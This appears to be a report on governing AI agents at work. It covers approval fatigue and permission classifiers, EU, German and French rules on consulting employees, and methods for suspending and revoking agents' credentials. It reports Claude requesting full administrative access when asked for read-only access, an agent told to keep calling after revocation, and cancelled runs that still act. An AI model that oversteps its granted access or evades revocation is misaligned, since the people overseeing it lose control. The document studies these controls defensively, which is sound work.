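| Preselected answer | Rights accepted | Excessive share of the rights kept | Average time |
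|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 21.0% | 26 minutes |
| Accept | 58.7% | 20.8% | 19 minutes |
| Reject | 51.8% | 22.9% | 21 minutes |

Preselecting "reject" made the students revoke more rights, but they were no better at revoking the correct ones. Preselecting "accept" saved time without harming the average result. Two students appear to have followed the default blindly, one by accepting everything and the other by rejecting everything. Two of the four researchers worked for Nexis, which makes the review software used in the experiment, although the disappointing effect on accuracy does little to promote the product.

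This is a weak test of automation bias. The software suggested the same answer for every right, so the students had little reason to think its suggestions were based on the particular case. An approver who sees that an agent has passed an automatic security scan has more reason to trust the result, so she may stop looking for faults the scan cannot detect. As a precaution, she could record her own view of the agent's permissions before she sees the scan.

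### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with dangerous ones. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. None of these commands could run. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring.

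Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automatic classifier, a program that blocks actions it rates as too dangerous, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. These included 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 of the commands the classifier missed, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point and still let 110 commands through.

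Testers also became less careful over time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's performance did not change with session length.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that the classifier worked better than people. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than programmers protecting their own work. Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment, and a classifier can catch more dangerous commands simply by blocking more commands overall. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

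People also avoid approval requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule to let certain commands run without a permission request. A company that requires too many approvals may therefore have less control than one that requires a few.

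This is only indirect evidence about approving registrations. A programmer may answer dozens of permission requests in an afternoon, while an administrator may see a few new agents in a week and have a full record of each. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests people push back more when they see a larger proposal, but they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they spotted a danger.

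Access reviews are closer to registration in that both concern standing permissions. But managers usually review many rights at once, and employees are already using them. Revoking a right may therefore interrupt somebody's work, which refusing a new agent usually does not.

Researchers could test real approvers directly by giving them registration records with known faults and counting how many faults they catch. None of the studies described here did this. A company could run a small version by occasionally submitting a harmless test agent with, say, an unnecessary right to send email. The test should also include records without faults, because otherwise an approver who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

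### Approving each agent or approving a policy

Many people who work on agent security want humans to approve policies and software to apply them. South describes three versions. In the first, an administrator sets limits, such as on spending, data and the number of calls, and software enforces them. In the second, a person approves a goal in ordinary language, for example "book this month's matching invoices", and software translates it into a narrow set of permissions. In the third, software allows routine actions and asks a person only when a request looks unusual.

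The best argument for policies is that people have limited attention. EU law requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but South warns that reflexive approval makes systems less secure. A policy can apply to every call, including those made months after the agent was approved. It can also catch an agent that has changed since then, even if the people who approved the original never hear about the change. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that software can be more consistent than a tired person.

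However, the software in that experiment was a classifier that judged each command in context. A fixed rule might do worse, or might be easier to predict and check. The classifier also missed some attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had improved it.

The argument for approving each agent by hand is that some important questions are hard to turn into rules. Software can check that the invoice agent has no right to release payments, but it cannot easily decide whether the accounts department should rely on the agent at all, or whether the finance director is willing to answer for its mistakes. A bad policy can also do more damage than a careless decision about one agent. If the company's policy treats creating invoice entries as low-risk, the company will admit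 every agent that does so.

Translating a request into permissions can also go wrong. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked it, so people who favour policies can point out that software caught the mistake. But the case also shows why somebody should inspect the permissions produced from a plain-language request, particularly when an agent wrote them.

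Even enthusiastic users of automatic approval keep some decisions for themselves. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automatic approval for all his own coding but switches to manual review when Claude comments on other people's work. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

The two approaches are easier to combine for admission than for individual actions, because admission involves far fewer decisions. People at the company can approve the invoice agent's purpose, tools and ceiling, and review them again when one of these changes or the approval expires. A gateway can then apply the limits to each call. If the agent tries to book an invoice that doesn't match an order, the gateway can refuse the entry and send the invoice to a clerk. The clerk will see only the unusual cases and have more time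 for each.

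## Must employees be consulted before an agent is introduced?

In the European Union, employers may be legally required to inform employees' representatives, ask for their opinion or get their consent before introducing an AI agent, depending on the country and the agent. The rules depend mostly on how the agent affects employees, so an agent that books invoices raises fewer legal questions than one that ranks employees.

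### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its most demanding rules cover systems it classifies as high-risk. Some of these rules apply to the provider, which develops the system, and others to the deployer, which uses it.

Under Article 26, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at work. A deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. If the deployer has reason to believe that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the supervisory authority. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the official text.

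Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. Halting a system this way does not revoke the agent's credentials.

Whether a workplace agent is high-risk depends on its use. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* says the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring. Task allocation counts only if it is based on people's behaviour or personal traits. An agent that shortlists job applicants would therefore normally be high-risk, but one that writes software would not be high-risk just because employees work with it. The list does not cover every AI system used in employment, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

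The invoice agent is not high-risk while it only books invoices and passes mismatches to a clerk. If the company began using the agent's records to judge how quickly each clerk resolves mismatches, the agent would probably become high-risk, even with the same permissions.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, the National Law Review reports. The postponement covers the parts of the Act that contain Articles 14 and 26. The new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Employers must still follow national rules on consulting employees in the meantime, which the Act leaves intact, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92* shows.

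### Information, consultation and consent

If an employer only has to inform employees, as under Article 26, it can introduce the agent once it has told them. If it has to consult them, it must give their representatives enough time and information to offer an opinion before it decides. The employer has to consider the opinion but can go ahead even if it is negative. If the employer needs consent, it cannot go ahead until the representatives agree or a body that can settle the dispute decides in its favour.

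In Germany, section 90 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to tell the works council, a body elected by the employees, about plans for working procedures, explicitly including the use of AI. The employer must also discuss the effects on employees with the council early enough for its suggestions to influence the plans.

Section 87 requires the works council's consent on subjects including health protection, rules on employees' conduct, and technical systems for monitoring behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides.

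*Betriebliche Mitbestimmung modernisieren*, a statement from the employers' association Südwesttextil, explains that German courts have held that the monitoring rule can cover a system merely because it is technically capable of monitoring employees. If the invoice agent records which clerk corrected each invoice and when, the works council may therefore have a right to refuse it, even if no manager intends to read the records. Security staff want detailed logs so that they can trace an agent's mistakes, but the same logs can make the agent harder to introduce.

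In French companies with at least 50 employees, the employer must consult an elected council, the *comité social et économique* (CSE), on new technologies and major changes to working conditions. It must also consult the CSE before deciding to use any method of monitoring employees. The employer does not need the CSE's consent, but must give it precise written information and give reasons for its response to the CSE's opinion.

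An employer that skips a required consultation risks a court order. The Cour de cassation (2024), France's highest court for employment cases, held that the omission is manifestly unlawful, which allows a judge to intervene in urgent proceedings.

### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court decided a dispute at a global manufacturer of medical technology. The company wanted its employees to try generative AI, so it let them use ChatGPT for work voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, and published guidelines on its intranet. The works council sought a temporary injunction to ban ChatGPT and other AI and to make the company take down the guidelines, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024).

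The works council argued that the company had grossly violated its right of consent, but the court disagreed and refused the injunction. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) emphasises that the employer provided no AI system of its own and did not require anyone to use one. Bird & Bird explain that the court saw no risk of surveillance by the employer because employees used ChatGPT only voluntarily and through a web browser. The court also found no right of consent under the rules on conduct and health protection.

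An employer could not safely rely on this ruling to introduce the invoice agent. The case concerned ChatGPT as a tool that employees chose to open, and the court did not consider a fully autonomous agent. With the invoice agent, the company would provide the agent, connect it to its accounting system and keep the logs, and clerks would have to deal with the invoices it passes to them.

### The Nanterre ruling on a pilot

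The dispute before the court in Nanterre, near Paris, began in January 2024, when a company told its CSE that it planned to introduce several applications that used AI. The CSE repeatedly asked for a consultation, but the company thought informing it was enough. According to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, the CSE went to court in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. In November the CSE went to court again because employees were already using the tools.

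The company replied that it was only testing the programs. However, it had given one of them, Finovox, to everyone who reported to the chief operating officer, and had trained the whole communications department to use Synthesia, which generates videos. This account comes from *Nanterre Court Of Justice Issues First Decision About Introduction Of AI* (2025) by Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers.

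On 14 February 2025, the court ruled that this pilot was really a first implementation. It suspended the tools until the consultation ended, awarded the CSE €5,000 in damages, and set a penalty of €1,000 a day for each violation of the order. Ogletree Deakins gives the maximum penalty period as 90 days, whereas Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French employment-law journal, gives 900 days.

The company also argued that the time for consultation had run out. The court rejected this because the consultation was still open when the CSE brought its case. The ruling was an urgent interim decision about tools that employees operated themselves, so it does not settle how a court would treat a fully autonomous agent.

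The ruling does not ban trials. An earlier Paris decision, from January 2024, distinguished a trial that helps an employer decide from one that carries out a decision already made. The employer there was testing a platform that compared the time employees spent on each task with a standard time. Although the test was temporary, the employer had already decided to introduce a new system, so it had to consult the CSE first.

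According to Semaine sociale Lamy, the number of employees involved also seems to matter. The company could plausibly call it a trial if an engineer and one clerk tested the invoice agent on last year's invoices and the finance director had not yet decided whether to use it. That claim would be much harder to make once the whole accounts department relied on the agent for current invoices.

### French rulings and agreements in 2026

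French judges have mostly sided with employees' councils on whether an employer must consult them, according to CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA*. One of the rulings, the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026*, mentions an AI agent, though only as a component of older software. It concerned CS Group, a software company that wanted to replace its system for recording employees' skills. The company argued that the old system already used AI, so replacing it did not introduce a new technology. The judge accepted that an "AI agent" already powered functions such as searching for skills, and that the new functions did not go much further.

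The court still required a consultation because the new software would affect employees differently from the old system, which only two business units had used. The new software would cover all employees, and managers would use the data in annual reviews. The judge suspended the deployment until the consultation took place, with a penalty of €500 a day for up to 90 days. An employer may therefore have to consult employees when it extends an existing agent to more people or gives it a new purpose, even if the technology has hardly changed.

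Less than two weeks later, a Paris court reached the opposite result in a case about a four-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot, for which employees could volunteer. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation* reports that the court found consultation unnecessary at that stage because the assistant was not meant for any particular task or job, and the CSE's fears about job losses and heavier workloads were hypothetical. An employer would find it harder to rely on these grounds for an agent that takes over a defined part of the clerks' work, as the invoice agent does.

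A court can also suspend a plan because the employer has tested too little. In September 2026, according to AFP, a court in Créteil suspended the press group Gisi's plan to cut eight sub-editors' jobs until the company had carried out full tests. Gisi estimated that AI could do 70% of the sub-editors' tasks, but the court found that, without a trial under real conditions, the plan posed a serious risk to employees' health. Together with the Nanterre ruling, this suggests that an employer planning a large change should consult employees before a realistic trial and complete the trial before cutting jobs.

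Some employers have negotiated rules in advance. The French postal company La Poste reached an agreement with four unions on 19 November 2026 (Clubic, *La Poste signe son premier accord sur l'IA*, 2026). The agreement forbids managers from basing decisions such as promotions and disciplinary measures solely on an AI system, and sets up a joint committee to examine the most important projects. The committee will meet only three times in its first year, so it cannot examine every new tool. The works councils (CSEs) keep their own rights.

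A union representative at the packaging manufacturer Albéa Tubes negotiated a consultation procedure, a register of AI tools and an alert system, according to Lefebvre Dalloz's *Comment j'ai négocié un accord de méthode sur l'IA dans mon entreprise*. The register could be useful for agents too, because employees' representatives need to know that an agent exists before they can ask about it. But the La Poste agreement deals with assistants such as Copilot, and neither account mentions rules for agents that act on their own.

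### A country without a general duty

US federal law gives employees no general right to be consulted about new technology. If a union represents them, the employer may have to bargain with it over changes to working conditions. Other employees usually have to rely on laws against particular harms, such as discrimination, and often cannot act until the harm has occurred or is imminent.

Employees at Meta challenged AI tools only after the company had allegedly used them to choose whom to dismiss. In July 2026, 26 employees asked a US federal judge to block their dismissals, claiming that the tools put people who had taken medical leave at a disadvantage. Meta denied wrongdoing and said that people had made the decisions. Wiessner's *Un juge américain refuse d'empêcher Meta de licencier les employés* reports that the judge refused an emergency order because the employees had not shown that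 losing their jobs would cause irreparable harm. Their claims went to private arbitration. A French CSE could have challenged such tools before the company used them, although it could not have vetoed them.

### The objection about delay

Employers object that consultation slows the introduction of useful software. An engineer could set up some agents in a day. In France, however, consultation can delay a project by one month, or two if the works council (CSE) appoints an expert, according to Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*.

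The objection is stronger in Germany, where section 87 requires consent and sets no deadline. Südwesttextil complains that the monitoring rule could come to cover more and more of a company's software. It wants the rule to apply only to systems that employers actually use for monitoring, and it wants works councils to give a reasoned first response within two weeks. It also wants employers to be able to act provisionally in urgent cases and consult afterwards. The governing coalition announced in July 2026 that it would simplify and speed up the introduction of software and updates connected with AI.

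Unions reply that consultation is of little use once employees depend on the tools. The French government presented a plan to roll out AI tools to all state employees two days before negotiations on AI in the civil service began. In its *Déclaration liminaire* (2026), the CGT union objected that deploying first and negotiating later is not real dialogue. Similarly, if the company had already moved two accounts clerks to other jobs because of the invoice agent, it would be much less willing to change or remove the agent.

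Refusing to consult can also take longer than consulting. The company in the 2025 Nanterre case waited about eight months before opening a consultation, and was facing a court order to suspend the tools more than a year after it first informed its CSE. CMS notes that a CSE is less likely to demand a formal consultation during a trial if the employer has informed it beforehand.

Agents complicate consultation because they change often. If every new model or tool required another round of talks, a German employer could spend much of the year negotiating over the invoice agent. The company and its works council could instead agree on a list of changes that need new talks, such as recording more data about clerks, and let the engineer make other updates without asking. They should also agree that the engineer can suspend the agent immediately if it causes harm, and that the works council will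 be consulted before he restarts it with new functions.

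## How is an agent's access withdrawn?

The engineer who can suspend the invoice agent in an emergency isn't necessarily the right person to retire or readmit it. Suspension has to be quick, and the company can reverse it if it was a mistake, whereas retirement and readmission can wait until the people who understand the risks have agreed.

The company could settle in advance who does what for the most likely triggers:

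| Trigger | First response | Who may act | Who must agree before the agent returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | Let the permissions expire, then retire the agent | Sponsor | All the approvers, as for a new agent |
| The sponsor leaves | Find a new sponsor; suspend the agent if nobody accepts within a week | Platform administrator | The new sponsor |
| A tool or model changes | Revoke the permissions that the change affects | Owner | The approvers of those permissions |
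| A credential leaks | Suspend the agent and replace the credential | Owner, sponsor or security staff | Owner and security reviewer |
| The agent behaves suspiciously | Suspend the agent | Owner, sponsor, security staff or monitoring software | Owner and security reviewer |

Many people should be able to stop an agent, but fewer should be able to restart it. Under rules Microsoft documented in September 2026, a sponsor can disable an agent's identity or "soft-delete" (reversibly delete) it, but only an owner or administrator can undo either step. Disabling an agent prevents users from reaching it and stops it getting new tokens, according to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's instructions. The head of accounts could therefore stop the invoice agent on a Sunday evening without waiting for the engineer, but she could not restart it alone.

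When nobody knows which agent is causing trouble, Microsoft offers policies that block whole categories of agents from logging in, without changing each identity. Microsoft recommends first running a policy in a mode that only reports its effects, so organisations have good reason to prepare one before an emergency. The policies do not stop people from creating new agent identities.

Permanent removal should need two people. The sponsor decides that the agent's work is over, and the platform administrator checks that nothing still depends on it. If one engineer could delete an agent without a second person, he could also delete the evidence of his own mistake. Companies that make programs the owners of agents need to be especially careful, because Microsoft allows such a program to delete agents without any human involvement.

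Whoever readmits an agent should not rely on the authority the company withdrew. In Zhu and Wang's scheme, an agent whose permissions came from a revoked grant can continue only with a new grant from an independent source. For example, if the company revoked the invoice agent's permissions because it suspected the head of accounts of fraud, her approval could not restore them.

### Automatic suspension and false alarms

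A person who sees an alarm after half an hour may be too late, since an agent that makes 100 calls a minute will have made 3,000 by then. Software can react within a second, but it can also stop an agent that has done nothing wrong.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) studied automatic revocation in a small laboratory using a canary key, a fake credential with no legitimate use. Any attempt to use the key raised an alarm, and a gateway then blocked the agent for 15 minutes. In 20 sessions with an attacking agent, the gateway blocked the attacker 19 times, and no attacker exported the protected records. But no attacker exported them in 20 further sessions either, in which Ghifiardi had closed the security hole without planting a canary key. The key helped to identify attackers but did not measurably reduce theft.

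In a separate test with a decoy login service, the gateway refused the attacker's next export within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, though the attacker still held a valid token. Meanwhile, all 100 requests from a legitimate client succeeded.

The false alarm came in a later test with several agents. A legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a canary key it came across instead, and lost its access. Security staff usually assume that only intruders touch a decoy, which was wrong in this case. In another run, a legitimate agent saw the canary key and did not use it. These are single runs with small models, so they show that false alarms can happen but not how often. Ghifiardi concludes that companies should treat the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence and respond with a narrow, reversible block.

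A simple calculation supports this conclusion. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, H the harm the agent would do before a person could react, and C the cost of stopping a healthy agent. Automatic action is cheaper on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + H).

Suppose the invoice agent could do €4,900 of harm before a person responds to an alarm, and a needless suspension costs €100 in clerks' time. Automatic suspension is then worthwhile if more than 2% of alarms are genuine. If the software deleted the agent instead, and repeating all the approvals cost €4,900, more than half the alarms would have to be genuine for deletion to be worthwhile. Software can therefore reasonably suspend an agent on weak evidence, but people should decide whether to remove it.

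The harm from a false alarm also varies. At the end of the month, a needless suspension might delay hundreds of payments. A sudden rise in bookings is normal then, as a clerk would know, but monitoring software might classify it as an attack.

An attacker could also trigger false alarms to shut down healthy agents. Ghifiardi's gateway accepted only signed alerts less than 30 seconds old and rejected repeated ones. It also had to identify the right agent, because a gateway that recognises agents only by their network address may block every agent behind a shared address.

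With a 15-minute limit, a real attacker can resume when the block ends if nobody has investigated. An agent that writes to the company's accounting records should therefore stay suspended until a person has looked at the alarm. The company might accept an automatic restart for an agent that only searches public web pages.

### The order of removal

In the constructed example, the company eventually retires the invoice agent because it is replacing its accounting system. The old system stays online for another year so that auditors can consult it, which means that any access left behind would still be useful to an intruder. The company removes the agent in this order:

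1. Suspend the agent. The engineer disables its identity and stops every running copy.
2. Block new tokens. Disabling the identity already does this in Microsoft's system, but another identity provider may have a separate setting.
3. Revoke the renewal tokens, usually called refresh tokens. These are longer-lived credentials that an agent exchanges for new access tokens without asking anyone again.
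4. End open sessions. The mail server, for instance, may check a token once and then keep the connection open.
5. Rotate shared secrets, which means replacing them. The gateway uses one key to reach the accounting system for several agents, so the engineer changes it in the gateway and the accounting system at the same time.
6. Remove local accounts and scheduled jobs. The accounting system may have its own account for the agent, and a timer may start the agent every night.
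7. Transfer data and duties. The clerks receive the list of booked invoices and take over the agent's remaining work.
8. Keep the log. Security staff copy it to storage that neither the engineer nor any agent can alter.
9. Delete the identity and mark the registry entry as retired.

The company must also notify the agent's counterparts and decide what happens to queued work.

In the first step, the engineer has to disable the agent's identity as well as stop the program. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents and found that the stop controls did not fully work in any of them, and that cancelled runs could still act.

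If an administrator revokes an agent's refresh tokens before blocking new ones, the agent can log in again and get replacements. If the administrator rotates a secret while the agent still has access to where it is stored, the agent can retrieve the new version. A forgotten nightly job might also restart the agent after everyone thinks it has been removed.

Deleting the identity first causes the most trouble. The local account and the nightly job would remain, but the record connecting them to the agent would be gone. Investigators who found an identifier in the logs could not easily tell which agent it belonged to or who was responsible for it. Microsoft automatically cleans up related objects when someone deletes an agent identity, but organisations cannot expect this to find an account inside another company's accounting software.

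Before the engineer suspends the agent in a planned retirement, the clerks should prepare to take over, or invoices will pile up. The final copy of the data has to wait until after the suspension. Otherwise the agent might book another invoice after the copy is made, and a clerk might then book it again.

After a credential leaks, the company may want to replace it and keep the agent. In Microsoft's system, this means replacing the credentials of the agent's blueprint, because agent identities have no credentials of their own. Any other agents that depend on the same blueprint will also need the new credentials. The engineer should identify these agents first, or fixing one agent will interrupt the others.

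### When a sponsor leaves

If the head of accounts resigns, the invoice agent keeps working, because it reads the mailbox and books invoices with its own access rights. Closing her account stops only the tasks the agent did with her rights.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how a sponsor's role passes to her manager. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, the system automatically makes her manager the new sponsor. But Microsoft's instructions for administrators list the transfer as a task that an administrator can add to a lifecycle workflow, an automated procedure for employees who change jobs or leave. Two other tasks notify the manager and any co-sponsors by email.

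Simform, a consultancy, concludes that the transfer happens only through such a workflow, and only if the employee's record names a manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* instead warns that, without the workflows, agents pass to a new sponsor without notification. A company without a workflow may therefore have agents with no sponsor, or sponsors who don't know about their agents. To avoid both problems, it should set up the transfer and the emails, and make sure every sponsor's record names a manager. An administrator can check the setup by assigning a test agent to a test employee and running the departure procedure.

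A successful transfer can still create problems. In the example, the finance director would inherit the invoice agent. The director helped to approve it and would now be asking to extend its permissions, so somebody else should approve the next extension. The director may also be too busy to look after the agent. If the director ignores the expiry notice for its access package, the access ends, which could stop the bookings in the busiest week of the month.

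If the sponsor is a group whose members are drawn automatically from employee records, a new member may have to wait up to 24 hours to act as sponsor, according to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*. The company should therefore add a replacement for the head of accounts before she leaves.

An agent's owner may have seen its secrets, so the company should replace them when the owner leaves, even if the agent continues unchanged.

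### Why a revoked token can still work

After the identity provider stops issuing tokens to an agent, the agent may still hold an old one. Whether that token still works depends on how each service checks it.

Some tokens are self-contained. The identity provider signs a statement of what the holder may do and when the permission ends, and the service verifies the signature without contacting the provider. This is fast and works during a network failure. But revoking a token changes only the provider's records, so the service keeps accepting the token until it expires.

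A service can instead check with the provider whether a token is still valid, a method called introspection. If it checks before every call, a revoked token can fail at once. The extra request takes time, though, and if the provider is unreachable, the service must either reject every call or accept tokens it has not checked. Reusing a result for a few minutes avoids some of the delay, but a revoked token will then work until the next check.

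The company also needs to know whether a thief could use a copied token. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that anyone who captures a bearer token can use it, whereas a key-bound token needs a fresh signature for each request. Key binding protects against someone who has stolen only the token, but it does not help the company stop the invoice agent itself, because the agent has the key.

OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing access tokens, has a procedure for revoking them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines an address where a program can tell the identity provider that it no longer needs a token. It requires providers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends this for access tokens.

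According to the final draft by Lodderstedt, if a program revokes a refresh token, a provider that supports revoking access tokens should also invalidate all access tokens that came from the same grant, meaning the original permission. Under the draft, revocation takes effect immediately, though in practice it may reach some servers later than others.

Revoking a token under RFC 7009 leaves much of the agent's access in place. RFC 7009 does not require services that verify tokens themselves to contact the provider, and it does not disable the agent's account. If the invoice agent has separate grants for the mailbox and the accounting system, revoking a token from one need not affect the other. The procedure also does not cover local accounts, shared keys or open sessions. The program that holds the token sends the revocation request. This works when an agent has finished its task, but a hijacked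 agent might never send the request, so security staff also need administrative controls at the identity provider.

### How many calls can follow a revocation

The company can calculate the largest number of calls an agent could make with a self-contained token after its revocation:

N ≤ r × (T + d)

Here, r is the number of calls per minute, T is the remaining life of the token in minutes, and d is any further delay before the service enforces the expiry, for example because its clock is slow. For an agent that makes 100 calls a minute, the limits before any delay are:

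| Credential | Calculation | Most calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, just issued | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| 5-minute token, just issued | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Token limited to 50 calls | Fixed by the limit | 50 |

A delay of one minute would add 100 calls to each of the first two figures. T is the token's remaining life, so if the company revokes a 60-minute token halfway through, the agent can make 3,000 more calls rather than 6,000.

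The formula works only if the agent cannot get another token, and it applies to each copy of the agent separately. If ten copies each make 100 calls a minute with their own 60-minute tokens, they could make 60,000 calls in total after revocation. This total excludes calls made before anyone revoked the token, so shortening the token's life is of limited use if nobody notices the problem for several hours.

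Short-lived tokens also have a drawback. South points out that long tasks may outlast their first access token, so the agent needs a secure way to renew it. If the company gives the agent five-minute access tokens and a refresh token that lasts for months, the refresh token is the more important credential to revoke.

### Credentials with a call limit

A credential with a call limit stops working after a fixed number of calls, however quickly the agent makes them. The agent must then request a new one, and the identity provider refuses if somebody has revoked the agent's access.

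Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compared this method with three others in a simulation published in March 2026. Time passed in abstract units called ticks. In the main scenario, an agent that synchronised sales data made 100 calls per tick, and the identity provider revoked its access at the very beginning. The results were:

| Method | Setting | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
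| Wait for the token to expire | 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Check with the provider at intervals | Every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Send the revocation to the agent | 5 ticks of network delay | 500 |
| Limit the number of calls | 50 calls | 50 |

All ten runs gave identical results because nothing in this scenario was random. The simulation therefore confirms that the program follows Parakhin's formulas, but it is not independent evidence of how real systems behave. One match between prediction and result is less exact than Parakhin claims, because the prediction for periodic checks uses a network delay of one tick instead of the five specified in the scenario. A delay of five ticks would have given an upper limit of 2,800 calls.

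The call limit's advantage largely disappeared with slower agents. In a banking scenario, ten agents each had a 50% chance of acting in any tick, and the revocation came 20 ticks before their tokens expired. They made about 30 unauthorised calls on average when the tokens were left to expire, about 32 with a limit of 60 calls per credential, and about 15 when the revocation was sent directly. A call limit is therefore most useful for fast agents, or where the limit is much smaller than the number of calls an agent could make before its token expires.

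In a third scenario, software revoked an agent's access when its "trust score" dropped after a burst of activity. The agents made about 16 unauthorised calls with a call limit and 2,951 with expiring tokens. But the tokens lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so none could expire. Parakhin also tested only one value for the score that triggered revocation. The simulation doesn't show how often a healthy but busy agent would lose its access.

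The most important assumption in Parakhin's simulation is that the agent keeps count of its own calls and requests a new credential when it reaches the limit. A hijacked agent could ignore the count, so in practice a service or gateway outside the agent's control would have to keep it. Services that accept the same credential would also need to share one count. Otherwise an agent with a 50-call credential could make 50 calls to each service.

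Smaller limits also mean more renewals. With a limit of 50 calls, the agent has to renew its credential for 2% of calls, and with a limit of 10, for 10%. Some calls also do more damage than others. Fifty calls might read 50 invoices or create 50 false ones, and Parakhin accepts that an attacker could choose the most harmful calls. Revocation cannot remove information that the agent has already read.

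### Credentials that a parent agent must keep renewing

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials that lapse unless a parent agent keeps confirming them. The parent regularly signs a short message, called a heartbeat, and sends it to its sub-agents. Each time a sub-agent contacts a service, it must present a recent heartbeat and a signature made with its own key. The service checks the heartbeat using its own clock and the parent's public key, which it has stored in advance. It checks the signature using the public key in the sub-agent's credential.

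To stop the sub-agents, the company stops the parent's heartbeats. It does not have to reach each sub-agent or service, so the method works even if the network has failed. The longest time that access can continue is

W + h + e,

where W is the greatest age at which services accept a heartbeat, h is the interval between heartbeats, and e is the largest difference between the clocks. With W at 30 seconds and h at 10, the limit is 40 seconds if the clocks agree. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. An agent that makes 100 calls a minute could make about 67 calls in 40 seconds.

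Deochake also tested the method with five agents that used GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. After the parent stopped, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 calls during the 44.7-second measurement. Agents with heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds, then stopped. Both groups made about four calls a second. At that rate, the ordinary tokens would have allowed about 14,000 calls in an hour.

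The one-hour token is a weak baseline, though. At the same call rate, five-minute tokens would have allowed at most about 1,200 calls, and introspection before every call might have allowed only a few. The strongest argument for heartbeats is that, unlike introspection, they work when services cannot contact the identity provider.

In another test, Deochake instructed an agent to ignore authentication errors and carry on. When the only safeguards were safety filters around the model, the agent made 20 successful calls after revocation. With heartbeats, it kept trying after its credentials had lapsed, but the services refused all ten attempts. The method works without the agent's cooperation, but someone still has to notice the problem and stop the parent.

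Lost heartbeats can also stop healthy agents, because a service cannot distinguish a network fault from a revocation. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts. Reducing the maximum age of a heartbeat from 30 seconds to 10 raised this to 1.11%. The company must therefore choose between stopping revoked agents sooner and interrupting healthy ones less often. The simulation assumed that heartbeats went missing independently, but if the program that sends them crashed, every agent that relied on it would lose access at about the same time.

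Heartbeats do not stop someone who steals the parent key, because the thief can sign new ones indefinitely. The company must then contact every service to make it reject the key. Deochake recommends keeping the key in protected hardware to make theft harder.

Services would also need new software to check the heartbeats. Deochake suggests giving the underlying tokens a long life, such as 24 hours, because access is supposed to end much sooner if the heartbeats stop. If the company gave the invoice agent such a token but the accounting system checked only the token's signature and expiry date, the agent could keep booking invoices for up to a day after its heartbeats stopped.

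## How do an agent's counterparts learn that it has been removed?

Disabling the invoice agent's identity does not remove it from the lists of trusted callers that the document-reading agent and the supplier's agent keep. Suppose the security reviewer has by now allowed the connection to the supplier's agent. The removal then affects five kinds of counterpart:

| Counterpart | What may remain | What has to happen |
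|---|---|---|
| Mail server | An open connection | Close the connection and refuse new ones |
| Accounting system | A local account; a key shared with other agents | Refuse new bookings, delete the account and replace the key |
| Document-reading agent | An entry on its list of callers; scans in its queue | Remove the entry and recheck the scans |
| Clerks and purchasing staff | The habit of acting on the agent's messages | Stop acting on them and find out who does the work now |
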